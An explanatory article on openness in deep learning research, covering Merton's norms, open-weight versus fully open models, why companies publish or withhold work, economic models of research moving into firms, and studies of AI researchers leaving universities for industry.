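# Open science in deep learning and the movement of research into companies

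## What open publication meant in deep learning

Open science means publishing research so that other people can read, check and build on it. It was strong in deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) behind current chatbots, image generators and speech recognition. For about a decade from the early 2010s, researchers in universities and companies posted their papers free of charge, and often their code and datasets too. Many company labs have since released less about their best systems, and people in the field disagree about how much of the earlier openness remains.

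A deep learning system is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, then repeatedly feed the network examples from a collection called the dataset, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. This process is called training, and it often takes millions of repetitions. Researchers compare methods by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way of scoring.

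Deep learning researchers post their papers as preprints and submit them to conferences, usually at about the same time. A preprint is a paper made public before reviewers have approved it, generally on arXiv, a free server that the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991. At conferences such as NeurIPS, a few other researchers judge each paper, and the organisers publish the accepted ones. Computer scientists regard these conferences roughly as highly as biologists regard journals.

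The expectation that scientists publish their findings is older than deep learning. Its best-known statement is in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), where the American sociologist Robert Merton described four rules that scientists treat as morally binding. One of them, which he called "communism", is common ownership of findings. A discovery builds on the work of earlier and contemporary scientists, so it belongs to the community, and the discoverer keeps only a claim to recognition. Scientists must publish to be recognized, which gives them a personal incentive to follow the rule. Secrecy breaks the rule even when the scientist gains nothing by it. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist and physicist whom later writers admired for his talent but criticized for leaving important results unpublished.

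Merton also saw that the rule would meet resistance in an economy that treats technology as private property, where inventors may withhold their knowledge. He quoted an American court ruling of 1897 that plainly stated this right. Academic researchers who take jobs in companies work under both systems at once.

### Five things that can be open

A deep learning result has at least five parts, and a lab can release any of them without the others, whereas Merton could write of each finding as a single thing. The paper explains the idea and reports the results. The code is the software, and code that runs a finished model reveals much less than code that trains one. The data is what the model learned from. The weights are the product of training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run or modify the model. The training details are everything else a person would need to repeat the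 work, including how the developers filtered the data, the order in which they ran the stages, the settings they chose, and how much computing they used.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was open in some of these respects and closed in others. The company posted the weights for download and published a technical report, a developer's own account of its model, released without peer review. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains definitions of open source, one participant noted that the weights carry the MIT License, which permits almost any use, but wanted the company to explain how it had processed its data and done the training. The Open Data Initiative's *If DeepSeek wants to be a real disruptor* (2025) rejected the label "open source" because DeepSeek had shared neither its code nor its training and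 evaluation data. About a week after the release, engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, began trying to rebuild the missing pieces, which the company's *Open-R1* lists as the training pipeline and the synthetic data (training examples generated by a model).

At the other end is the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi.

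| | DeepSeek-R1 at release | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Technical report | Technical report |
| Code | No training code | Training, evaluation and infrastructure code, in 17 repositories |
| Data | None | 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data |
| Weights | Yes | Yes, plus 380 checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) |
| Training details | Partial description | Logs of 58 training runs and a description of the data pipelines |

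DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model and K2-Horizon a fully open one. Most downloadable models are closer to DeepSeek-R1. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 language model releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria. None of the 27 open-weight releases came with training code or with data that an outsider could replicate, while all 14 releases in the open-source group had both. Islam and Zaman point out that some of that difference follows from how they grouped the releases. The two groups' total scores could still have overlapped, but the best-documented open-weight release met 10 criteria and the worst-documented open-source one met 14.

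A model can also be closed while the paper about it is open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places Flamingo, a Google model that answers questions about images, at the fully closed end of its scale because outsiders cannot use the model at all. But its developers described it at length in a 2022 conference paper. This counts as open science if the standard is sharing ideas, but not if outsiders must be able to test the model. Much company research from the open decade was published this way, which matters when comparing that decade with the present.

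The science outsiders can do with a model depends on which parts of it they have access to. Users of a closed model enter text and get back text produced by a hidden procedure. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines open-weight models fairly strictly, requiring the complete weights, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to compute the exact probability the model assigns to every possible continuation of a text. These do not show users what data the model was trained on.

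*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) distinguishes "completeness", how much a developer releases, from "openness", how freely the licences let others use it. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the framework has 17 items, including preprocessing code, evaluation data and sample outputs, so a list of five is a coarse grouping. People still disagree about what counts as "open source". According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), the Open Source Initiative's definition accepts sufficiently detailed information about the training data in place of the data, and critics contest that choice.

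### How openness became normal

Machine learning, which includes deep learning, had its first public fight over journal subscriptions. In October 2001 Michael Jordan, a researcher at Berkeley, circulated a letter in which forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, then the field's leading journal, resigned. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, later central figures in deep learning, signed it. Jordan (2001) wrote in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* that a university paid 1,050 dollars a year for unrestricted access and an individual 120, and that none of the money reached the authors. Commercial publishers had been useful when papers were distributed in print, but the internet now carried them at almost no cost, so a subscription mainly kept readers out. The signers supported the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), founded the year before,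 which anyone could read free online and whose authors kept their copyright.

Holte (2001), the old journal's executive editor, replied five days later in *Machine Learning journal* that the publisher already posted accepted papers free of charge until they appeared in print, and that authors could keep copies on their own websites permanently. If so, access improved less than is usually said, and the bigger change was that researchers, who ran the new journal themselves, set the terms. They still ran it two decades later, when Schölkopf (2021), in *Message from outgoing co-EiC Bernhard Schölkopf*, described JMLR as having quickly become the field's flagship. As an outgoing editor he was not a neutral judge, but submissions had grown from around 30 a month in 2013 to well above 100.

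The dispute resumed in 2018, when Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal. Researchers signed a pledge not to submit to it, review for it or edit it. *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018) cites a count by the magazine *Science* of about 3,000 signatures by 15 May, mostly from academics. *Asian Scientist* singled out Yann LeCun, an academic who was also director of AI research at Facebook at the time. So the head of a company lab was asking a commercial publisher to follow the academic rule. Both protests were about access to papers, and neither called for the release of code, data or weights.

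Researchers also shared datasets, because sharing them was useful. MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, gave early researchers a common test. ImageNet did the same on a far larger scale. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published its millions of labelled photographs in 2009. From 2010 to 2017 an annual challenge used part of the collection, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories and test images whose labels the organisers kept private. In 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a deep neural network. Its five best guesses missed the correct category for about 15 percent of the test images, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. Every team had the same training images, so better data could not explain the gap, and much of the computer vision field soon changed its methods.

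Shared software frameworks then made published work easier to reproduce. A framework is a library that handles the laborious part of training, mainly working out how each weight affects the error. Google released TensorFlow for free in 2015, and Facebook did the same with PyTorch in 2017. A student could then rebuild a published network in an afternoon, where it had once taken weeks. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) credits shared datasets, benchmarks and code with much of the field's progress. Li and her co-authors direct a university institute and want universities to take the lead again, but both frameworks came from companies.

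### Academics inside companies

The ImageNet result also made Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton valuable to companies. In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a tiny company that Hinton had set up with the other two, and all three joined Google, though Hinton kept a part-time post at Toronto. In December Facebook hired LeCun to run a new AI lab, and he also kept a position at New York University. Albergotti (2024) writes in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* that technology companies attracted academics with higher pay and a promise that they could go on publishing. This is a journalist's retrospective account and mentions no contracts, so the promise may have been only a recruiting pitch. The account still fits Merton's picture of science. If a scientist's reward is recognition, and recognition depends on publication, then a job that forbids publishing takes away something that salary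 does not obviously replace.

Some researchers who moved to companies kept the academic standard for publication. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) quotes a 2024 argument with Elon Musk in which LeCun, who had by then worked in industry for more than ten years, said that work counts as science only if others can reproduce it, which requires a published, reviewed and sufficiently detailed description.

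Google's publication of the transformer in 2017 is the most often cited example of openness in deep learning. Earlier language networks mostly read a sentence one word after another. A transformer compares every word with every other, scores how relevant each is to the other, and uses those scores to compute a weighted average that updates its representation of each word. The comparisons can run in parallel, which suits the graphics chips used for training. *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by eight authors, was posted on arXiv in June and presented at NeurIPS in December. It described the design, reported results on a public translation benchmark, gave the training settings and linked to the code. Google also patented the design but never earned much from the patents.

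By the five kinds of openness, that is close to a full release. The larger version of the model trained in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips, so a decently equipped university group could repeat the experiment without asking Google for the weights. Albergotti credits the paper's wide circulation with speeding up the development of large language models, including OpenAI's GPT. Nine years later, *K2-Horizon* still uses the transformer, but its largest model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Few outsiders could repeat that from a paper alone, however complete. As training grew more expensive, the weights, the data and the training details came to matter more, and a good paper provided less of what outsiders need to check a result.

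### The norm and the practice

What researchers expect one another to share has never exactly matched what they release, even far from any company. For *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists*, Bray and von Storch (2014) asked climate scientists, who have little commercial reason for secrecy, questions based on Merton's norms. They strongly favoured giving colleagues access to data after first publication, but split widely over whether a scientist may keep early findings secret to secure the credit. Only 286 people answered, about 7 percent of those invited, so the exact proportions are unreliable. In a broader survey, *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, only a small majority of researchers showed commitment to common ownership of findings.

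A deep learning paper can be published without its code or data. NeurIPS encourages authors to release both, but they may answer "no" on its checklist, which *OliO* (2026), a paper on forecasting, reproduces. Reviewers may not reject a paper for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution.

In deep learning, the open science norm is the expectation that researchers publish findings with enough method, code and data for others to check and build on them. Counts of papers, datasets and downloadable models measure the practice of open publication. Merton inferred the norm from what scientists wrote about their work and from their indignation at breaches, and surveys and review rules now add to that evidence. The practice and the norm can change separately. A company's researchers may publish less while still believing they ought to publish, or they may keep publishing after they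 have stopped disapproving of colleagues who don't. A company that withholds a dataset has changed its practice, but whether the norm has weakened too depends on how other researchers, including the company's own, respond.

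## Why companies publish research and why they withhold it

A company that pays for research can usually keep the results secret. During the open decade of deep learning, many companies published anyway and had commercial reasons to do so.

Apple used to ban its researchers from publishing, to protect anything that might end up in a product. In October 2015 academics told Bloomberg that the ban was hurting the company (9to5Mac, 2015). Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at Toronto, called Apple "completely out of the loop", and Yoshua Bengio said that the strongest researchers did not want to work where everything was secret. In December 2016 Apple announced that its scientists could publish. According to Fortune (2016), the ban had made it harder to attract top researchers and had led some people to doubt that Apple was at the cutting edge. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, whom Apple had recently hired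 to direct its AI research, said that the aim was to attract and keep talent (SiliconANGLE, 2016). The critics were not neutral. Academics like openness, and Yann LeCun, who also argued for publishing, was recruiting for Facebook. Apple's reversal is better evidence that secrecy hurt recruiting, because the company gave up some secrecy to make it.

Publishing helps companies with more than hiring. A paper accepted at a selective conference gives customers and investors evidence of skill that an advertisement cannot. Releasing code for free encourages outsiders to use a firm's tools. A student who learns PyTorch at university can start work at Facebook without retraining, and some outsiders fix its faults without being paid. Other researchers try a published method on problems its inventors never considered, and report where it fails. Scientists who publish also hear about other people's discoveries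 earlier and in more detail. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, calls this a "ticket of admission" to outside science.

These gains build up over years and are hard to measure. The main drawback, helping competitors, can come within months. A lab may try dozens of designs before one works, and a paper lets a competitor skip the failures. Even a vague announcement that some method works at large scale shows rivals where to spend their money. Disclosing some parts of a model carries other risks, such as copyright claims over the training data.

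### What permission to publish is worth

If scientists value publishing, a firm that allows it should be able to pay them less. Comparing salaries across jobs can hide this effect, because the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money. Stern, then an economist at MIT, therefore compared offers made to the same person. In 1998 and 1999 he surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs, and studied the 66 who had received at least two offers, 166 offers in all. Across the whole sample, salary had almost no connection with permission to publish, but among offers to the same person, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25 percent less.

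Publishing could instead have raised pay, because firms whose scientists publish may do better research, and a scientist in a strong bargaining position can claim part of that gain. Among these biologists, the taste for publishing evidently outweighed any such effect. The finding also suggests that the "ticket of admission" may explain less of the benefit of publishing than it seemed to. Earlier work on drug companies had found that firms with strong incentives to publish were about 40 percent more productive in research. Stern calculated that lower salaries alone, by letting those firms hire more people for the same budget, could account for about two-fifths of that advantage.

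His sample was small, and more than nine in ten of the offers allowed publishing, so the 25 percent figure rests on perhaps a dozen jobs that did not. When he left out university posts, which is closer to the choice between two companies, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant. According to *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Williams, 2015), the 2004 journal version lowers the estimate to about 20 percent and finds a similar pattern outside universities. Williams adds that the data cannot show whether scientists accept lower pay because they love science or because publishing helps their careers. The next employer can see a scientist's publications but not secret work, so a scientist may take lower pay now to earn more later. If that is the main motive, permission to publish should be worth less in a company whose name on a CV is already a strong credential.

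Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering to choose between hypothetical jobs, and found that the value they placed on publishing varied widely. The median candidate wanted 18 percent more pay to give up publishing, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015), while 24 percent of candidates wanted nothing extra. Among those most likely to go into industrial research, more than a third would have given it up for free. Some candidates would not have given it up at virtually any price.

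Stern studied real job offers, which are better evidence that researchers give up pay to publish than the hypothetical choices in Sauermann and Roach's survey. But the survey is much larger, and its respondents varied in how much they valued publishing, which matters for company policy. A firm that bans publication can still fill most of its posts. However, candidates who thought themselves especially able, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more extra pay to give up publishing, and they also wanted higher salaries where publishing was allowed. The firm therefore has to pay extra for some of the people it most wants, which fits what happened to Apple. Over time it would also accumulate researchers who never cared much about publishing, so the norm of publishing could weaken inside the company even if nobody changed their mind.

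### Which research ends up inside firms

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) uses Stern's wage discount as evidence for a broader theory of which research belongs in universities and which in firms. The theory focuses on who decides what a scientist works on, which is the scientist in a university and the manager in a firm. It sets aside the usual explanation that firms neglect basic research because competitors can copy the results for free.

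In their model, an idea must pass through *k* stages of research, and it yields a product worth *V* only if every stage succeeds. In the simplest version, one scientist works on each stage and follows one of two strategies. The "practical" strategy succeeds with probability *p*. The "alternative" strategy may be more interesting, but it doesn't move the idea to the next stage. Nobody knows in advance which strategy the scientist will prefer, but with probability α it will be the practical one. A scientist could earn *R* in another profession, and suffers a loss equivalent to *z* in money if required to follow the less attractive strategy.

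A university lets the scientist choose, so it only has to match the outside job:

wₐ = R

A firm always orders the practical strategy, which the scientist will dislike with probability 1 − α, so it has to pay compensation:

wₚ = R + (1 − α)z

Consider the last stage. The firm's expected payoff is pV − wₚ. The university's is αpV − wₐ, because its scientist does the useful thing only a fraction α of the time. By directing the work the firm gains (1 − α)pV, and it pays an extra (1 − α)z in wages. The factor 1 − α cancels, and the firm does better when

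pV > z

At an earlier stage *i*, success brings only the chance to attempt the next stage. Write Πᵢ₊₁ for the value of that chance, meaning the larger of the two payoffs at stage *i* + 1. The condition for moving stage *i* into a firm becomes

pΠᵢ₊₁ > z

Suppose a chain of three stages leads to a product worth $4 million, where *p* and α are both one half, *R* is $100,000 and *z* is $400,000. The university then pays $100,000 and the firm $300,000. This gap is much wider than Stern found, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The calculation starts with the product and works backwards.

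| Stage | Value of success | p × value of success | Payoff in a firm | Payoff in a university | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $4,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,700,000 | $900,000 | Firm |
| 2 | $1,700,000 | $850,000 | $550,000 | $325,000 | Firm |
| 1 | $550,000 | $275,000 | −$25,000 | $37,500 | University |

The third column exceeds *z* in stages 3 and 2, so a firm does better than a university there, but not in stage 1. A firm would lose money on stage 1, so the product will never exist unless a university does that stage. Aghion and colleagues prove that, in general, it is never better to have a firm do an early stage and a university a later one, because the value of success rises along the chain while the price of the scientist's freedom stays the same.

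They also prove that firms should take over at an earlier stage when *V* is higher. In this example, the first stage moves into the firm once the product is worth more than $5 million. So if companies start to expect much more money from language models, their model predicts that companies will bring in research they once left to universities, even if nobody's values change.

Research can also move into companies too soon. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which a product takes eight stages of research, and adding scientists to a stage raises its chance of success. The best plan keeps the first three stages in universities, which gives the product a 7.8 percent chance of appearing. If firms instead buy the idea as soon as they can profit from it, only the first stage stays in a university and the chance falls to 4.4 percent. Firms have to pay private wages, so they put only about two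 scientists on the second stage, which then succeeds 20 percent of the time instead of 50. The example exaggerates the gap because it assumes university scientists cost nothing.

A further version allows for discoveries that lead somewhere else. Here the alternative strategy sometimes starts new lines of research, with probability pᵣ. If it starts γ of them, each worth Π\*ₒ, the condition becomes

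pΠᵢ₊₁ > z + pᵣγΠ\*ₒ

An idea should stay in universities longer when the value of the new lines of research it could open is counted. Firms ignore this value because the new lines are too far from any product to be worth pursuing at private-sector wages. The transformer shows how large the value can be. Google's researchers presented it as a translation method, and within a few years people were using it to generate text, recognize images and predict the shapes of proteins.

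For the question of openness, though, the model has a serious gap because its firms never publish. It assumes that universities publish whatever they do not sell, and that a firm which buys an idea gets exclusive rights and a promise of silence from the seller. These assumptions rule out a case like Google's 2017 paper. Aghion and colleagues come closest to such a case in a version where managers have to spend effort to find out what their scientists are doing, and otherwise leave them alone. They mention 3M and Google, which apparently let certain employees spend a day a week on their own projects. As a project nears completion, managers have more reason to check on it, and the firm becomes more controlling. This version is about scientists' freedom to choose their topics. If permission to publish works the same way, firms would withdraw it as research gets closer to a product.

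The model also leaves out the cost of computers. It includes only pay and, in one version, supervision, but a university may be unable to afford the machines for even an early stage of work on large AI models. It doesn't include rival firms racing along the same chain, which is when a published paper does the most commercial damage. It also assumes that a firm can own an idea at every stage, which fits drugs better than AI.

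### Patents

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years from filing, in return for a public description of it. This exchange suits drug companies because chemists can identify a patented molecule in a competitor's pill, and a competitor who alters the molecule usually has to run new clinical trials. Once a drug company has filed for a patent, it loses little by letting its scientists publish. That may be one reason nearly all the jobs in Stern's sample allowed publishing.

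A method for building or training a neural network is harder to protect with a patent. In the United States, a 2014 Supreme Court decision on abstract ideas made many software patents difficult to defend. Engineers can often change a design slightly and get much the same result. A competitor that copies a training method also uses it on its own servers, where the patent holder cannot see it.

Google's transformer patents show how little protection a patent can provide. The first US patent, from October 2019, claims a network with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. OpenAI's first GPT model, released in June 2018, used only a decoder. Google later obtained a patent on decoder-only versions too. Nearly every large language model now uses some form of the transformer, but suing another large technology company would have been risky, since such companies hold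 their own patents and can sue back.

Secrecy requires no filing and protects things that patents handle badly, such as how a lab filters its data or which experiments failed. But researchers who change jobs take a good deal of knowledge with them, and California, where many of the leading labs are, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Even so, secrecy may keep a lab ahead for some months, which in a fast-moving field can be worth more than a patent that arrives two years later. A drug company can publish a discovery and still own it, but an AI company mostly has to choose between publishing a discovery and keeping control of it.

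### Withholding for the sake of safety

Companies also defend secrecy on grounds other than profit, saying that publication would help people do harm. OpenAI cited possible misuse when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, and both safety and competition when it withheld details of GPT-4 in 2023.

The argument has a long history in computer security. By custom, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Publication usually helps defenders more than attackers, because one repair can fix the flaw for everybody. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers cannot assume their own publications will do the same. How much a paper helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether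 publication leads more people to look for a remedy, whether a remedy is possible, and how quickly it can reach everyone who needs it. A software flaw can usually be repaired and the repair sent out quickly, but publishing a method for imitating voices helps defenders less, because no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

On this view, there is no general answer to whether AI research should be open. A lab could reasonably publish an idea but withhold the model's weights, or describe a flaw but withhold the program that exploits it.

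Critics reply that safety is a convenient excuse. Outsiders cannot tell whether a lab is withholding a method to protect the public or to protect its lead over competitors, and the lab itself decides whether secrecy is justified. Some restrictions are openly commercial, such as the embargo that Google DeepMind reportedly placed on strategically valuable papers. Secrecy can also reduce safety, because independent researchers cannot check unpublished work for faults.

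A company's safety reason for withholding research can be true even if the company also has commercial motives. The reason is more believable if the missing detail would be useful to attackers and not mainly to competitors, and if the company has shared it with people who can use it for defence. It is also more believable if the company loses something by withholding the detail, or says when it will publish it.

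### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI posted a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods that the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers, and the labs said they pose no immediate threat to the public. The labs reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact timeline of the discoveries.

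Shevlane and Dafoe's questions are fairly easy to answer for the methods. Attackers could certainly use them, because a published attack on a cipher soon becomes a program that people can run without understanding the mathematics. It is less certain whether attackers will get the knowledge anyway. Two labs found weaknesses separately within months, so others with comparable models probably can too. The labs pointed out that American labs are not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy can only delay them.

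Time matters here, though, because the remedy exists but spreads slowly. Anyone who runs a vulnerable system can switch to the post-quantum standards without knowing how the attack works. But the two companies, which know more about the danger than almost anyone, expect to finish their own switch only in the first half of 2027, and had previously planned to take several years. Most hospitals, banks and public offices will presumably be slower. Publishing the methods now would help attackers immediately and do little for defenders.

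The argument is weaker for the other things the labs withheld. Without the name of an algorithm, an organisation with hundreds of systems cannot tell which to replace first. Bitcoin's owners had the same problem, since the signatures that authorize payments rely on elliptic curves, a type of mathematics the statement doesn't mention. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and then fell back within hours. Official notices three days earlier had not helped. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat, while in a separate notice the NSA alone warned of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. But a name would tell attackers, and the AI models they use, exactly where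 to look, so a reasonable person could decide either way about publishing it.

The timeline would be less obviously useful to an attacker. It would show competitors when each lab's private models reached this level of ability, and it would let outsiders check the claim that the labs told the government "promptly". The labs gave no separate reason for withholding the timeline. The methods also have commercial value if they include the techniques researchers used to get such results from a model.

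Other facts weaken the suspicion of a cover. The two companies are fierce competitors, yet each gave up the chance to be first to publish a result that would have made its researchers famous among cryptographers. They also shared the findings with a government that can act on them. Anthropic had recently published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind most of the post-quantum standards, so it was not keeping all its cryptographic work private. The labs still gained publicity for models that nobody outside can try.

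The government's involvement in the decision makes a purely commercial motive less likely, but it introduces a different one. The NSA protects American communications and also intercepts foreign ones, so it has a use for a weakness that other countries do not understand. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming "the private holding" of two labs and the officials they consult. By Merton's standard the objection is right, because cryptographers outside the labs and the governments involved cannot check the result, correct it or build on it. Confidence in a cipher has always depended on many independent people trying to break it, which the labs themselves gave as their reason for doing the research.

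People who find a security flaw ordinarily set a date for publishing it, but Anthropic and OpenAI set none. The safety reason for withholding their methods will weaken as organisations replace the vulnerable systems, though slowly, because attackers could still use the methods to read old encrypted messages they have stored. If the labs have not published their methods by the time those messages have lost their value, there will be a much stronger case that their motive is commercial.

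## Who leaves universities for companies

A company's secrecy takes more away from public science if its employees would otherwise have published. Moves from universities to companies are hard to count because the usual way to track scientists is through their papers, and those who stop publishing when they take a company job disappear from that record. In 2026 two groups of economists avoided this problem by linking papers to separate records of where the authors worked.

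Two studies from 2026 found a large shift of AI researchers towards companies, mostly among people early in their careers. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues) used American payroll data, and *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu) used career profiles that people post online. Their main trends end by about 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the evidence for the boom that followed comes from a smaller survey and news reports.

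### Linking papers to payrolls

American employers report every worker's pay to their state each quarter, for unemployment insurance. The US Census Bureau combines these reports into a dataset that covers more than 95 percent of private-sector jobs and identifies each worker by an anonymous code. The papers came from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that lists authors and their institutions but not their dates of birth or home addresses, so a common name at a big university could belong to several people.

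To tell them apart, Akcigit and colleagues searched for people with the author's name who lived within 50 miles of the institution on the paper, and found that institution in the Census Bureau's register of employers. They kept only people whom the institution had employed within two years of the paper's publication, according to payroll data. This worked for 63 percent of paper-author pairs. It failed for people who lived far from the institution they listed, and it could miss doctoral students whose stipends do not count as wages. The researchers counted people as AI researchers if they published most often in AI or one of six related fields, such as computer vision or mathematical optimization. This gave them 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021.

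"Industry" in this study means any employer outside higher education, so it includes hospitals as well as Google. The study assigns people with two jobs to the sector of the better-paid one. A professor who takes unpaid leave to work for a company, or works part-time for one that pays more than the university, therefore looks the same in the data as a professor who has resigned.

### How many leave

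The share of AI researchers in the study who worked in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Universities also gained researchers, though fewer than industry did. By the study's rounded counts, universities had 3,800 AI researchers in the early 2000s and 12,000 around 2020, while industry went from 3,500 to 22,500.

AI researchers were also leaving universities faster. Akcigit and colleagues measured this with a yearly exit rate, the share of university AI researchers from the previous three quarters who now work elsewhere.

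| Yearly exit rate from academia | Early 2000s | Around 2010 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| 40 and over | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| All AI researchers | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.4% |

The rate at which older researchers left also nearly doubled, but from almost nothing. At the 2021 rates, about 29 percent of researchers under 40 would leave within five years, compared with about 5 percent of older researchers.

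But the younger group includes doctoral students, because people enter the data with their first paper and many students publish while a university pays them as teaching or research assistants. When one of them graduates and joins a company, that counts as an exit from academia. Akcigit and colleagues do not separate these students from assistant professors who give up a post, whose departure is a much bigger loss to a university. Their figures suggest that many of the leavers were students or postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after the doctorate). In a smaller sample of people who changed jobs, two years before moving, those who went to industry earned roughly a third less than those who moved between universities.

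About 70 percent of the people who left were still in industry five years later, so a sizeable minority had presumably come back. Miserocchi and colleagues measured movement in both directions among computer scientists around the world. In an average year between 2000 and 2023, 5.9 percent of those in academia took a job in industry, while 1.7 percent of those at most firms and 0.6 percent of those at six large technology companies moved to academia. Allowing for the size of each group, there were about seven moves out of academia for every three into it.

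### Which companies they join

Until 2017, about 2.6 percent of AI researchers under 40 left academia each year for incumbent firms, meaning those more than 20 years old with more than 1,000 employees, and about the same share left for other employers. By the end of the data, the rate for incumbents had risen to 3.8 percent, while the rate for other employers had not changed. Older researchers shifted only slightly towards incumbents.

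Akcigit and colleagues connect the change with Google's publication of the transformer in 2017. The transformer improved steadily with more data and computing, so it suited firms that already had large datasets, expensive machines and products to put the models in. The timing fits, but the definition of an incumbent may explain part of the change. Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018. Unless the Census Bureau dates the company differently, a graduate who joined Google in 2016 counts as joining a younger firm, and one who joined in 2019 as joining an incumbent. Facebook, founded in 2004, was still too young to count as an incumbent in 2021, as were OpenAI and Anthropic.

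The published figures group firms together, so they don't show how much Google's age matters. If its new employees had only changed category, the rate for other firms should have fallen unless other young firms hired more people to make up the difference. The rate didn't fall, but such hiring is plausible because Facebook was expanding its AI lab in those years. The rise in the overall exit rate doesn't depend on how Google is classified.

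Miserocchi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using a fixed list of six "top firms": Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta (Facebook's), Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. Three years after finishing their PhDs, 5 percent of 2005 graduates and 11 percent of 2020 graduates worked at one of the six. This list also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which hired many researchers after the trends in both studies end.

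### Pay

Pay for the top AI researchers rose much faster in industry than in universities. Akcigit and colleagues found that the 99th percentile of AI researchers' annual earnings in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In universities it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to roughly $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields, the gap grew by 75 percent.

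Only about 225 people, one percent of the 22,500 AI researchers in industry, earn this much. Their pay is also not directly comparable with that of the best-paid professors, since a company may pay someone for running a division as well as for research. At the 90th percentile, which covers more people, industry pay rose from $236,000 to $517,000 while university pay hardly moved, from about $184,000 to $186,000. Average university pay for AI researchers fell 22 percent after inflation, but Akcigit and colleagues attribute much of that to the growing number of students and adjunct teachers in the data.

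Pay changes among researchers who actually move are a better guide to the choice facing an ordinary researcher. Akcigit and colleagues used an event study to compare AI researchers who left for industry with AI researchers of similar age, in the same field, who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those who left for industry had seen their earnings rise 63 percent relative to those who changed universities. For scientists in all fields, the premium was 23 percent. A typical AI researcher who left for industry gained much more than most doctoral candidates in Sauermann and Roach's survey wanted for giving up publishing, though the extra pay also has to make up for other losses, such as the freedom to choose topics.

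The payroll data probably understate the highest pay. They include stock options that employees have used, but not unused options or later gains on shares. They also end in 2021, before the largest offers. Meta reportedly offered one researcher, who had co-founded a start-up, $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*. That offer is a poor guide to typical salaries, but no pay in the data is close to it.

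### Where new PhDs go

Miserocchi and colleagues matched people who published papers at 89 computer science conferences, by name and employer, with career profiles from a large professional networking site. This gave them about 150,000 people, 56 percent of whom reported a PhD. Unlike the payroll data, the profiles cover many countries, but people write their own and may leave jobs out.

Three years after graduation, 61 percent of people who earned PhDs in 2005 worked in academia, compared with 47 percent of those who earned them in 2020. The share in tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent professorship, fell from 26 to 15 percent. The shift to companies was at least as large among graduates of the 50 strongest departments as among other graduates, so companies were not only taking people universities would not have hired.

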